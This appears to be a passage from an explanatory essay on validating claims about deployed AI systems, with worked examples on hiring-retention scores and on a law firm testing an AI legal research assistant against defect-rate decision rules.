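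The duty to reconsider is the most demanding. Suppose the employer discovers that its records counted the end of seasonal contracts as resignations. It would have to reassess the applicants it had turned down, correct the scores on file and perhaps tell anyone who had received the old scores. It can only do this if it has kept the scores, the model version and the applicants' details, so it has to plan for such errors before it rejects anyone.

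### Three claims behind one rejection

The employer's plan depends on three claims: that this applicant will probably leave within a year, that this applicant lacks diligence, and that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. The managers treat one accuracy figure as support for all three.

The forecast is the easiest claim to support. The employer has to separate resignations from dismissals, decide what to do about people it stopped tracking, and test the model on people like its current applicants. It should also expect large errors when predicting outcomes for individuals. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which researchers submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes for teenagers and their households from a 15-year survey. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship,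 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for being laid off.

They then use their own method to reject the conclusion that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The survey had only 4,242 families, which is very few for 12,942 variables. It also over-represented poor families and covered the teenagers at a volatile age. Another study reached 0.53 for the hourly wages of people in their forties. They conclude only that, with the data typically available, predictions of this kind beat chance but are very likely to be poor overall, especially for young and marginalised people. That result doesn't give an employer a figure for retention, but it is a reason to ask the vendor how often the model is wrong about individuals.

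Researchers later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why some predictions were wrong. One girl's grades were better than predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded. A rejected job applicant may also know something the data left out. For example, she may have a gap in her career because she was nursing a parent who has since died. Such a fact suggests that the people in the data may be the wrong comparison for her, though Mukundan and colleagues don't think it automatically yields a new probability. The employer would have to reconsider the forecast and explain whether the fact changes it.

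Mukundan and colleagues say the assessor should require the deployer to withdraw the diligence claim, including from the reason codes attached to rejections and the guidance given to managers.

The claim about better recruitment concerns a policy, and a good forecast doesn't establish it. Rejecting everyone likely to leave might keep vacancies open for months, or turn away people who would have done excellent work for ten months. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Michael Kane, treat the step from a score to a decision as a separate inference with three conditions. The decision rule must reflect the institution's goals, be fair across groups and have no undesirable side effects on the wider system compared with other rules. Mukundan and colleagues would not approve automatic rejection until the employer has evidence about the policy and the current applicants. They would assess any narrower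 use separately, and any approval would specify the job family, the population, the outcome, the permitted role of the score and the review procedure.

### Why accurate forecasts don't reveal a hidden trait

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims about a criterion, such as staying for a year, which a tester can measure directly, from claims about a construct, such as diligence, which a tester can only infer from other measurements. The wider the gap between what the tester measured and what the claim is about, the stronger the evidence has to be.

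Mukundan and colleagues argue mathematically that more data of the same kind will not close this gap. Suppose that 100 past employees had low scores and that 70 of them left within a year. One explanation is that the 70 who left lacked diligence and the 30 who stayed had it. Another is that 80% of each group were diligent, and those who left had long commutes or better offers. Both explanations fit the employer's records perfectly, but a low scorer has a 30% chance of being diligent under the first and an 80% chance under the second.

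In general, let *o* stand for everything the employer has recorded and *z* for the hidden trait. The distribution of the records is *p*(*o*), and an account of how the trait relates to them is *q*(*z* | *o*). Together they give

*p*<sub>q</sub>(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*), with Σ<sub>z</sub> *p*<sub>q</sub>(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*).

The second equation holds because, for any record, the probabilities of the different values of the trait add up to 1. The employer can therefore use any account *q* and the predicted records will be the same. Statisticians call the trait non-identifiable from such data. Another million employment records would allow a more precise estimate of *p*(*o*) but provide no evidence for one account over another. Inspecting the model wouldn't help either, since the employer could see which features lowered a score and still not know whether they indicate laziness.

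This argument can be taken too far. With no restrictions on *q*, nobody could infer anything hidden from anything observed, and an interviewer who judges diligence from a conversation would have the same problem as the model. Mukundan and colleagues accept that the problem depends on the trait and on the assumptions. A more modest and useful conclusion is that the managers' reading rests on some assumption beyond the records, which the employer has to state and defend. For diligence, the employer has no standard like the specialists' grades that researchers used to test the eye software.

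The deployer could try to show that the scores measure diligence. Salaudeen and colleagues describe the usual tests for a construct. The scores should agree with other measures of diligence, such as how reliably people finish comparable tasks, and should not track things meant to be distinct from it, such as the length of the commute. Agreement alone can mislead. If managers' ratings and promotion records both favour people the managers like, they will agree even if neither measures diligence.

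Sometimes the institution can act without settling what explains a score. Mukundan and colleagues would have the assessor check whether the same action is justified under every credible explanation. Offering low scorers a choice of shifts might be sensible whether they are unreliable or merely live far away, but rejecting them for lack of diligence makes sense only if they are unreliable.

Omitted information causes a related problem, which Mukundan and colleagues illustrate with university admissions. Suppose that university performance *Y* depends on a test score *X*₁ and on the quality of the applicant's school *X*₂:

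*Y* = α + β₁*X*₁ + β₂*X*₂ + ε,

where the error ε averages zero whatever the score and the school. If the university leaves out school quality and fits a line to test scores alone, the slope *b*₁ differs from the true coefficient by

*b*₁ − β₁ = β₂ × Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) ÷ Var(*X*₁).

If both variables are standardised, β₁ is 0.3, β₂ is 0.4 and the correlation between scores and school quality is 0.5, then the fitted slope is 0.5, and two fifths of the apparent effect of the test score comes from school quality. The university may still predict marks quite well, but if it reads a low score as a limited capacity to learn, it penalises the student for having gone to a worse school. It can't fix this just by adding every variable it can find, because controlling for something that two other variables both influence can bias a causal analysis, and each extra piece of personal data needs its own justification.

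### The outcomes nobody sees

The employer knows how long people stayed only if it hired them. Suppose its recruiters used to hire applicants with a string of short jobs only when they interviewed very well, and most of those hires stayed. A model trained on the hires will predict that applicants with short jobs are likely to stay. If the employer then scores everyone before the interview, the model will make the same favorable prediction for applicants the recruiters would have rejected. In other cases the model can be too pessimistic, and the employer has no evidence about kinds of applicants it never hired.

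Once the model starts rejecting people, the gap also hides its mistakes. The data show an error when a hire leaves after a month, but not when the model rejects an applicant who would have stayed for ten years. The employer can therefore keep reporting good accuracy among its hires while turning such applicants away.

Retraining on the same sort of data doesn't solve this. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple constructed example in which the system accepts only people with one value of a feature and every recorded outcome is positive, so the data never contain a counterexample. The designers want a model that remains the best available for the data its own use produces, but learning only from accepted people can leave them with a model arbitrarily far from that one.

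Employers can make things worse by recording a missing outcome as a bad one. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, breaks the chance of a recorded success into three parts:

P(recorded success) = P(seen) × P(recruiter acts | seen) × P(success | seen and acted on).

Suppose recruiters look at half the applicants from some group, advance a fifth of those, and find that half of the ones they advance succeed. The recorded success rate is 5% of all applicants in the group. A model that counts the other 95% as failures will learn to predict that such applicants rarely succeed, even though half of those who were advanced did. The review recommends marking the unobserved outcomes as missing. Even the 50% rate doesn't measure how suitable the group is in general, because recruiters chose which applicants to advance.

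Outside researchers face the same gap. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied hiring models from the vendor pymetrics but could not establish whether the applicants those models systemically rejected would have done the jobs well. The researchers also did not know how hiring managers used the recommendations, so they could not trace the effect on final decisions.

An employer can fill the gap by ignoring the scores for a random share of vacancies and tracking everyone it hires. That would test the forecast on a wider range of applicants and show whether using the scores improves retention. Mukundan and colleagues allow for this kind of controlled evaluation if it is separately authorised and has safeguards. They also warn against treating past hiring decisions or human ratings as an unbiased standard.

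Testing the claim would take many hires. Suppose 60% of hires normally stay for a year and the employer hopes the scores will raise that to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 350 hires with the scores and 350 without them. A supermarket chain could hire that many people in a season, but a dental practice never could. The practice might borrow the chain's results, but it would then have to justify applying findings about shelf-stackers to receptionists. More realistically, it would stop rejecting people automatically and use the score, if at all, for something less drastic.

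### From good method to an enforceable duty

The reasoning in a Validity Case is close to Freiesleben and Zezulka's four-step procedure, which ends by narrowing the claim to fit the evidence. Their account of ImageNet, a famous test of image recognition, shows how a narrower claim can survive when a broader one fails. When researchers rebuilt the test with fresh images, models scored roughly 11% to 14% worse, so the original scores could not be taken as general error rates. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so the claim that one model beats another held up well. An employer could use a similar result to choose between two vendors, but it would still not know how many applicants either model would misjudge.

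Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief that Salaudeen and three colleagues wrote for policymakers, reduces their framework to what someone claims, what they tested and whether the two match. A small employer could check all three in an afternoon and would immediately see that evidence about retention was being used to support a claim about diligence.

Salaudeen and colleagues also give the employer its best reply. They draw on two testing specialists, Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who argued that a test can be valid for a practical use if it reliably predicts the outcome that matters, even when nobody agrees on what trait it measures. The employer could therefore stop claiming that the score measures diligence and keep using it to predict length of stay. Mukundan and colleagues accept much of this, since they hold that a forecast can be sound even when its explanation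 is unknowable. But the employer must then defend the rejection on expected length of stay alone, and explain why that is a relevant and permissible reason to refuse someone a job. The applicant can also answer this claim more easily, because she can talk about her plans for the next year but has little way to prove that she isn't lazy.

These methods differ from the Validity Case mainly in who bears the consequences of a failed claim. Researchers who find that a benchmark doesn't support their conclusion can write a more cautious paper. An employer that finds the same problem with a score may have to change whom it interviews and reopen old rejections, so it has an obvious incentive not to look. Mukundan and colleagues therefore want the duty to have legal force, and look for its basis in *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised a fundamental right to privacy.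 Under that judgment, a state measure that intrudes on privacy must be proportionate to a legitimate aim. They argue that when judging proportionality, a benefit that depends on an inference should count only as far as the evidence supports the inference, and they would extend similar scrutiny to private institutions.

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) had reached a similar position from European law. It starts from a gap in data protection law. People can usually get an incorrect record corrected, but the European Court of Justice has held that the law is not meant to ensure that decisions based on the record are accurate. The law therefore gives little help to a job applicant who accepts everything in her employment history and objects only to what the employer concludes from it.

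The proposed right would apply to "high-risk" inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages a reputation, or if it is hard to verify and used in important decisions. "Lacks diligence" meets both conditions. Before using such inferences at scale, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for them, why the inferences are relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. Because this requirement covers only use at scale, the organisation could still run the experiments needed to answer these questions.

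Two of those three explanations concern acceptability, which a test of accuracy can't settle. A postcode might help predict who stays in a job but also stand in for ethnicity. From 2010, Germany's data protection law imposed a similar duty on credit scoring, requiring scientifically sound methods and relevant data and barring scores based only on a person's address. The rule is no longer in force, but it shows that a legislature can write such a duty into law.

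Wachter and Mittelstadt would also let people contest an inference afterwards. If a company wrongly infers that someone owns a home, both sides have an interest in correcting it. If it predicts that the person will default on a loan within five years, there is nothing yet to correct, so they can only add information or dispute the prediction's relevance and reliability. The company could still keep its view. Mukundan and colleagues go further by requiring that a reviewer be able to disregard an unsupported output and correct the decision. This stronger remedy seems better suited to hiring, because an employer that has already filled the post has little reason to reconsider an applicant.

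Trade secrets are an obstacle to both proposals. Wachter and Mittelstadt warn that European law on intellectual property and trade secrets could let companies withhold much about their models. They would still require an organisation to disclose at least what it intends to infer, how far it relies on proxies for sensitive traits, and any counterintuitive links it draws, such as between how someone clicks and their creditworthiness. An employer could tell applicants all of that without publishing the model.

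### How well the proposal stands up

Anyone who demands "enough" evidence has to decide how much is enough, and can't derive the answer from the data alone. One assessor might accept a model that wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten, because the alternative is a tired recruiter with 400 applications. Another might refuse it because the errors fall mostly on people who have been ill. Mukundan and colleagues concede that evidence standards involve value judgements, and they offer no universal accuracy threshold. They ask the assessor to justify the standard based on the claim, how severe and reversible the errors are, who suffers them and what else the institution could do. They also want the assessor to set the standard before testing where feasible, with advice from the people affected. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise hold that the consequences of being wrong must inform how much evidence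 to require. Setting the standard in advance stops an employer from choosing it after seeing the results, though two honest assessors could still disagree about the same model.

A critic could also point out that human decisions seldom face this burden. Few managers have had to prove that their interviews measure diligence, and a rule that requires proof only for software might push employers back to something worse. *Decision Traces* (2026) gives some grounds for this worry. In data on hiring insurance agents, the keywords that automated screening used as a sign of experience were anti-predictive, meaning they pointed in the wrong direction. Keyword screening is much simpler than a predictive model, and employers had presumably trusted it because it looked like common sense.

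Mukundan and colleagues reply that human alternatives, such as interviews and work samples, need equivalent scrutiny, including validation. The reply is consistent, but a regulator whose powers cover only AI couldn't enforce that requirement. Their question about justified reliance helps somewhat, because an employer that must compare the model with feasible alternatives has to examine its interviews at least once. It may find that the model is poor and the interviews are no better, so that neither provides much reason to reject anyone.

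Generated text makes the burden heavier. The hiring model produces one number, while a summary of a patient's record may contain dozens of claims, any of which could be wrong in a way that matters. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a summary that turns "possible drug reaction" into "drug allergy". They also cite a test on 100 emergency visits in which the older model GPT-4 invented content in 42% of its summaries and left out clinically relevant information in 47%, although the average potential harm was low. No hospital could write a justification for every sentence. It would have to justify kinds of claim, for instance that the summaries preserve how certain the original doctor was, and test for each kind separately. (Testing the text alone would not be enough for a chatbot that patients use themselves, since its value also depends on what they tell it and how they understand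 the reply.)

Nobody knows whether Validity Cases work, as Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge. They add that "a completed template alone provides no assurance," and rely on an assessor with expertise in the subject, access to the evidence, independence and enough time. Such people are expensive, and an employer that chooses and pays its own assessor will be tempted to choose a lenient one. Vendors could cut the cost by sharing evidence between customers, though each employer would still have to make the case for its own setting.

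They propose judging the scheme by whether assessors reach consistent and reasoned decisions, whether people who were wronged get a remedy, and whether decisions improve on those made under existing oversight. A regulator could start testing consistency fairly cheaply by giving the same hiring file to ten assessors and counting how many would withdraw the claim, ask for more evidence, or let the employer go ahead.

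## What the deployer's record should contain, with a worked legal example

Ten assessors are unlikely to agree about a hiring file if the employer hasn't written down exactly what it claims and what result would refute it. Reynolds offers a 13-field form for this, called a projectibility declaration. A deployer would complete one for each claim before opening the final test results. The completed declarations, plus a list of claims the deployer hopes to make but hasn't tested, would make up most of its deployment record.

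The name comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green. It fits equally well the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. A model's high score on a law exam is ambiguous in the same way. The model may reason well about law, or it may answer well only when the question includes the relevant law. More exam questions of the same kind won't settle which is true, just as more employment records couldn't settle whether low scorers lacked diligence. A law firm would have to test whether the model can find the law for itself.

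### The thirteen fields

The declaration begins with what somebody actually recorded (the source observations) and the cases or outcome that the deployer wants to draw a conclusion about (the target). Five more fields describe them:

- the object, which is the system or workflow under test
- the unit and population, meaning what counts as one observation and which cases qualify
- the conditions of use
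- the outcome and loss, meaning what counts as a failure or a cost
- the period

The deployer should fill in these five items for both the source and the target, because any mismatch between the two needs its own evidence.

The deployer also lists defeaters, which are differences that could plausibly change the result, and matches a test to each one in the evidence design. The decision rule states in advance which results would support the claim, defeat it or leave it unresolved. An "interface" field records how the claim relates to neighbouring claims in a longer argument, and a "transmission" field records what information must stay attached to a result when someone combines it with another. Finally, the deployer lists its update triggers.

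Reynolds wants every entry to be a value, a sampling rule or a named document. The table gives invented entries for the most important fields, as a clinic using the eye software might fill them in.

| Field | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "Patients at risk of eye disease" | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy who attend this clinic between January and June |
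| Object | "IDx-DR" | Software version 2.1, the clinic's one camera, operators with four hours' training, and the written referral instruction |
| Outcome and loss | "Accuracy" | A patient whom the software clears and whom specialists grade as having more than mild retinopathy |
| Defeaters | "Results may vary" | More patients over 60, whose photographs the software often can't grade; a replacement camera |
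| Decision rule | "Performance must be acceptable" | Support: 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 15% of cases. Defeat: 95% confidence that it misses more. Anything else: unresolved |
| Update trigger | "Regular review" | A new software version, a new camera, or two missed cases in a month |

The object and the outcome probably cause the most trouble, because two studies can name the same product or both report "accuracy" and still measure different things. The decision rule is the easiest field to leave out, but if a clinic can't name a result that would make it stop using the system, it hasn't made a claim that evidence could test. Reynolds also acknowledges that a deployer could fill in every field and still have a worthless record, for instance if the specialists' grades were unreliable.

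### Why two sound studies may not add up

In an example from Reynolds, a model answers 90% of a set of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. Separately, lawyers who review drafts from a research application catch 99% of its fabricated citations. A partner at a law firm might conclude that reviewed memos are almost always right, or multiply the two figures and expect 89% of them to be right.

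Neither study measured whether the application finds the cases it needs. If it misses a controlling case on 20% of requests, a fifth of the memos are seriously defective, even though both studies' findings are still true. Nothing in those memos would reveal the omission, and the lawyers check only the citations that are there.

Reynolds writes the general point as

warrant(*C*₁) ∧ warrant(*C*₂) ⇏ warrant(*C*₂ ∘ *C*₁).

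Having good grounds for each of two inferences doesn't guarantee good grounds for chaining them. The declaration would reveal the problem here because the outcome entries don't match. The benchmark study counts correct answers, the review study counts fabrications caught, and the firm wants memos that omit nothing important. The firm could fill the gap by preparing its own list of authorities for each request and having reviewers check the memo against that list.

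A subtler failure can occur even when every field matches. Suppose a benchmark study finds that systems with higher scores produce fewer defective drafts. A review study then finds that lawyers catch 90% of the defective drafts from the same systems on the same requests. Let *B* be a system's benchmark score, *D* the state of its draft and *Z* the state of the final memo. Then

P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ<sub>d</sub> P(*Z* | *D* = *d*, *B*) × P(*D* = *d* | *B*).

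For each possible state of the draft, the firm multiplies the probability of that state at a given score by the probability of the final result given both the state and the score, then adds up the products. The benchmark study supplies P(*D* | *B*), but the review study supplies only P(*Z* | *D*), which leaves out the score. The firm can safely use that figure if *Z* is independent of *B* given *D*, meaning that once the firm knows the state of the draft, the score doesn't help it predict whether review will work. Without that independence, the total is correct only if the errors happen to cancel out.

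In a hypothetical example, a high-scoring system and a low-scoring system each produce 100 drafts, with 10 defective drafts from the high scorer and 30 from the low scorer. Reviewers catch 36 of the 40 defective drafts, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems, the firm expects one defective memo to remain from the high scorer and three from the low scorer. But the high scorer mostly omits cases, which reviewers tend to overlook, while the low scorer mostly invents them. If reviewers catch only six of the high scorer's defective drafts and all 30 of the low scorer's, the system with the better benchmark score leaves four defective memos and the other leaves none.

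The firm can avoid this by using the transmission field to record each defect's type and keep it with the result. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) similarly treats invented authorities and misattributed support as different verification problems. In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a legal AI tool from Thomson Reuters, to prepare briefs. The briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). In an extract from the opinion at The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the court explains that the lawyer's main brief described a sentencing enhancement as reversed when the court had upheld it. Checking that the cited case existed would not have caught this error.

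### Legal tools advertised as free of hallucination

The companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations also inferred performance from design. Their tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and a language model writes an answer from the results. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters credited the trusted content in its Westlaw database with preventing hallucinations. Neither company published evidence that its finished product worked as well as the design implied.

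Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the claim in *Hallucination-Free?*. They publicly registered 202 legal questions before the test, so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones that made the tools look bad. They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

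The LexisNexis slogan was true in a narrow sense, because the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also be free of hallucination. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it produced a real case decided by another judge. LexisNexis (2024) still repeated its promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations" in response to the study.

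These rates describe products from spring 2024, and LLRX cautions against applying them to newer products. Both companies disputed the findings. Magesh and colleagues also chose challenging questions, and they say their figures do not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in ordinary work. A law firm therefore shouldn't copy "17%" into its record as its own expected error rate, but it should add "real citation, wrong proposition" to its list of defeaters.

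Two later tests are more encouraging but still don't give a firm the figure it needs. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, gave 210 research questions to three smaller legal tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without AI. The AI products scored 79% to 81% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part.

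Thomson Reuters has since tested its own product, CoCounsel Legal, on 50 tasks that it estimated would take a lawyer an average of six hours each. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experienced attorneys preferred CoCounsel's work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks, and that it finished each task in under eight minutes. The paper gives no rate for unsupported citations or omitted cases.

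### A law firm tests its assistant

In Reynolds's invented example, an employment-law group in Ontario is considering an AI research assistant. A lawyer submits a request, and the application searches the firm's licensed database and drafts a one-page memo, which a lawyer must review line by line. The developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for the underlying model, but the developer's test supplied the relevant materials with each question. The firm needs to know whether the application can find current Ontario law, so it runs its own test.

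The firm considers only two kinds of request: whether a termination clause in an employment contract is enforceable, and how much notice of dismissal a court would probably think reasonable. A request qualifies if it is in English, concerns Ontario law and includes the relevant dates and facts. The firm freezes the whole configuration, from the model build to the instructions for reviewers. It then develops its prompt and scoring rules on older closed files and keeps a later block of files for the test. It takes 200 requests of each kind from that block, with no more than one from any client's file.

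Before the application drafts anything, two supervising lawyers independently list the controlling authorities for each request. They resolve their disagreements where they can and mark the rest as disputed. Without these lists, the firm might treat whatever the software found as the right answer. The application then drafts two memos for each request, one from the normal search results and one after the firm has inserted similar-looking but irrelevant cases near the top of the results. Different lawyers review the two drafts, and blind scorers grade each memo before and after review.

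A memo is defective if a citation can't be traced to a real source, if a cited passage doesn't support the point attached to it, or if the memo omits an authority on the list. The firm will accept defects in fewer than 3% of final memos, but it won't accept a single untraceable citation. It has reason to be strict. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve AI-fabricated material.

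The firm sets its decision rule before the test and applies it separately to each request type and search condition. The claim is supported if the upper 95% confidence bound on the defect rate is below 3% and no untraceable citation remains. It is defeated if the lower bound is above 3% or any untraceable citation remains. Any other result leaves the claim unresolved.

Suppose the scorers find one defective memo in 200. The upper bound is the true defect rate *p* at which the firm would have only a 5% chance of seeing one defect or none:

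(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ + 200*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹⁹ = 0.05.

The solution is 2.35%. If there are two defects, the left side gains a term for the chance of exactly two, 19,900*p*²(1 − *p*)¹⁹⁸, and the bound rises to 3.11%. With 18 defects, the firm looks instead at the lower bound of 5.90%, the rate at which it would have only a 5% chance of seeing 18 or more.

| Request and search condition | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% bound | Untraceable citations left | Result |
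|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary search | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Upper, 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Upper, 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary search | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Lower, 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Lower, 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

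The firm can't assume that review works equally well for every type of memo. Under ordinary search, review reduced the number of defective termination-clause memos from 38 to one, but the number of defective notice memos only from 52 to 18. If the firm combined the two types, it would report a final defect rate of 4.75%, which is far too high for termination-clause memos and far too low for notice memos.

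The unresolved result was very close, since two defects in 208 files would have put the bound just below 3%. But the firm can't keep adding files until the claim passes, because that would give it repeated chances to succeed by luck. It would need to plan a new sample in advance. It also can't combine these memos with the ones from ordinary search. Three defects in 400 would give a bound of about 1.9%, but that bound wouldn't apply specifically to searches where irrelevant cases crowd the results.

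One memo makes the difference between "supported" and "unresolved", and scorers may disagree about that memo. When Magesh and colleagues had another grader label a sample of 48 answers, the new labels matched the original ones 85.4% of the time. A firm's scorers might agree more often on a narrower task, but the firm should still keep the counts and the disputed memos along with the label. Even if the firm finds no untraceable citations in 200 memos, the true rate could be as high as 1.5% at the same level of confidence.

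Reynolds notes two further weaknesses in the statistics. The simple bounds don't account for the same lawyers reviewing many of the files, and testing four combinations raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. If every true rate were exactly 3% and the tests were independent, that chance could be as high as 19%.

The firm would need more than the supported claim to decide whether to use the assistant. It would have to compare using the assistant with full review, using it with a lighter check, using it only to suggest searches, and not using it at all. The comparison should weigh lawyers' time and the risk to client confidentiality. The firm should also score some memos that its lawyers wrote unaided. Given how the lawyers did in the Vals AI test, the firm's existing work may not meet the 3% standard.

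### The finished record

The firm can now write its one-page record. The entries below adapt Reynolds's example and put the intended and validated claims at the top.

| Entry | Research assistant, termination-clause memos |
|---|---|
| Intended claim | The reviewed memo cites the controlling cases, and each citation supports its point |
| Validated claim | Under ordinary search, fewer than 3% of reviewed memos on eligible requests have a substantive defect |
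| Source observations | Scores for 200 requests: 38 defective drafts, 1 defective final memo |
| Target | Final memos on eligible termination-clause requests in the next six months |
| Object | The model build, database index, search settings, prompt, template, citation checker and review instruction, each with its version |
| Unit and population | One logged request per client file, in English, on Ontario law, with dates and facts; no novel constitutional issues |
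| Conditions | The firm's licensed database, ordinary search and line-by-line review |
| Outcome and loss | Untraceable citation, unsupported point or omitted authority; lawyers' minutes as a separate cost |
| Period | Test: the later block of closed files. Use: six months from the date of signing |
| Defeaters | Irrelevant cases high in the results (unresolved: 2 defects in 200, upper bound 3.11%); new reviewers; new case law |
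| Evidence design | Test files kept apart from development files; authority lists written before the drafts; separate results for each request type |
| Decision rule | Upper bound below 3% and no untraceable citation. Result: 2.35% and none |
| Interface | This study replaces the developer's benchmark as evidence and does not confirm it |
| Transmission | Keep request types and defect types separate in any later analysis |
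| Update triggers | A change to the model, search settings, prompt, office or review procedure; a rebuilt index; any untraceable citation in a final memo |
| Not supported | Unreviewed drafts, other offices and later builds (untested); reasonable-notice requests (defeated) |

The interface entry needs explanation. The frozen application has only one benchmark score, which is the same for all 200 requests, so the score can't explain why one memo failed and 199 passed. To find out whether the benchmark predicts defects, the firm would have to run several systems on the same requests. It doesn't need to do that for this decision, because it has measured the defects directly.

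The validated claim is also weaker than the intended one because it concerns a rate across many memos. From that rate, a lawyer with a single memo can conclude only that it probably cites the controlling cases.

### What reopens the record

When an update trigger occurs, Reynolds would reopen only the claims that the change affects. If the firm adopts a new model, it can keep its eligibility rule, authority lists and scoring guide, but it has to produce and score new memos. If it changes only the review procedure, it can probably reuse the old drafts and have lawyers review them again.

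Reynolds lists any update to the database index as a trigger for reopening the record, which seems too strict for legal research. The database changes whenever a court publishes a relevant decision, so the firm might have to reopen its record every week. It could freeze the index, but then the memos would start to omit new controlling cases, one of the defects the firm wants to prevent. A more workable rule would allow routine additions, require lawyers to rescore a few memos each month, and reopen the record only after the index is rebuilt or an important appellate ruling on termination clauses is issued.

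The firm also depends on its supplier to announce changes to the model. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, so a six-month record could easily outlast the model it describes unless the supplier keeps the old version available. If a firm can't freeze the model, Reynolds would give it only a narrower or conditional permission, and accepts that rapid turnover will make some uses impractical.

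### When 400 files are too many

One objection is that few firms could spare the time for this test. Two lawyers would have to prepare 800 lists of authorities between them, which would take about 310 hours at the pace of lawyers in the Vals AI test (about 23 minutes per question). The firm would then need 800 reviews and 1,600 rounds of scoring. The total would still be far less than the more than 15,000 hours that Thomson Reuters (2026) says went into its own benchmark for CoCounsel.

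Reynolds replies that broad permission needs a lot of evidence because it is a large claim, and that a firm with less evidence can make a smaller one. The arithmetic supports this. If a firm tests *n* memos and finds no defects, the upper 95% confidence bound on the defect rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is 9.5% for 30 memos, 5.8% for 50 and just under 3% for 99. A firm that tested 50 termination-clause memos and found no defects could therefore write "fewer than 6% are defective". That may be good enough if a lawyer uses the memo as a starting point and still does an independent search.

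A small firm could also skip the test with irrelevant cases and mark that condition as unresolved. Reynolds suggests combining a modest audit of closed files with a log of incidents and a shadow phase, in which the software runs alongside ordinary work but doesn't affect what clients receive. The record would have to list rare failures and omitted authorities as open risks.

Software can do some of the checking. The Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, offers free tools that compare AI's legal work with real court records, so a firm could check every memo for untraceable citations. Automating the harder checks is less reliable. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether five models could find errors planted in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also penalises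 false alarms, was only 55.0%. If both figures cover the same excerpts, about three in five of its warnings were false. All five models struggled with the subtler errors.

Because narrower claims take less work to support, a firm whose claim has failed may be tempted to keep narrowing it until it passes. Suppose most of the 18 defective notice memos concerned senior executives. The firm could exclude executives and report a much better result from the same data, but some of the improvement would be due to chance, so it would have to test the narrower claim on new files. Reynolds allows the firm to fall back on a lesser use, such as search suggestions for notice requests, if it specified that option before the test.

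### What the deployer can copy from a card

A developer's card can save the firm some work, mainly on the source side of the declaration, but even there an average may hide what the firm needs to know. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant context to benchmark questions and made 32 comparisons across models and tests. In the median comparison, scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven percentage points on average, but gains and losses cancelled out, so the overall score moved by less than one point. A law firm worried about irrelevant cases in its search results would want the developer's results by question, or at least by type of error.

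The table below combines Reynolds's division of labour with what model cards and system cards usually contain.

| Field | From a model card | From a system card | Only from the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source observations | Test scores | Scores for particular configurations | Results on its own files |
| Target | Intended uses, as background | Intended uses, as background | The cases it wants to make a claim about |
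| Object | Model name and version | Safeguards and other components | Its prompt, database and review procedure |
| Unit and population | Description of the test data | Description of the test tasks | Its requests and its rule for sampling them |
| Conditions | Thresholds used in the test | Tools and effort settings used in the test | The settings and instructions its staff use |
| Outcome and loss | The developer's error measures | The developer's error measures | Which errors matter here and what they cost |
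| Period | Model date | Release date and later corrections | Dates of its files and of the planned use |
| Defeaters | Untested factors and caveats | Known failures and limits of the tests | Differences in its own cases and workflow |
| Evidence design | How the developer tested the model | How the developer tested the system | Tests of those local differences |
| Decision rule | Nothing | Nothing | The whole entry |
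| Interface | Nothing | Nothing | The whole entry |
| Transmission | Error rates by group | Results by type of failure, if published | Request types, defect types and shared reviewers |
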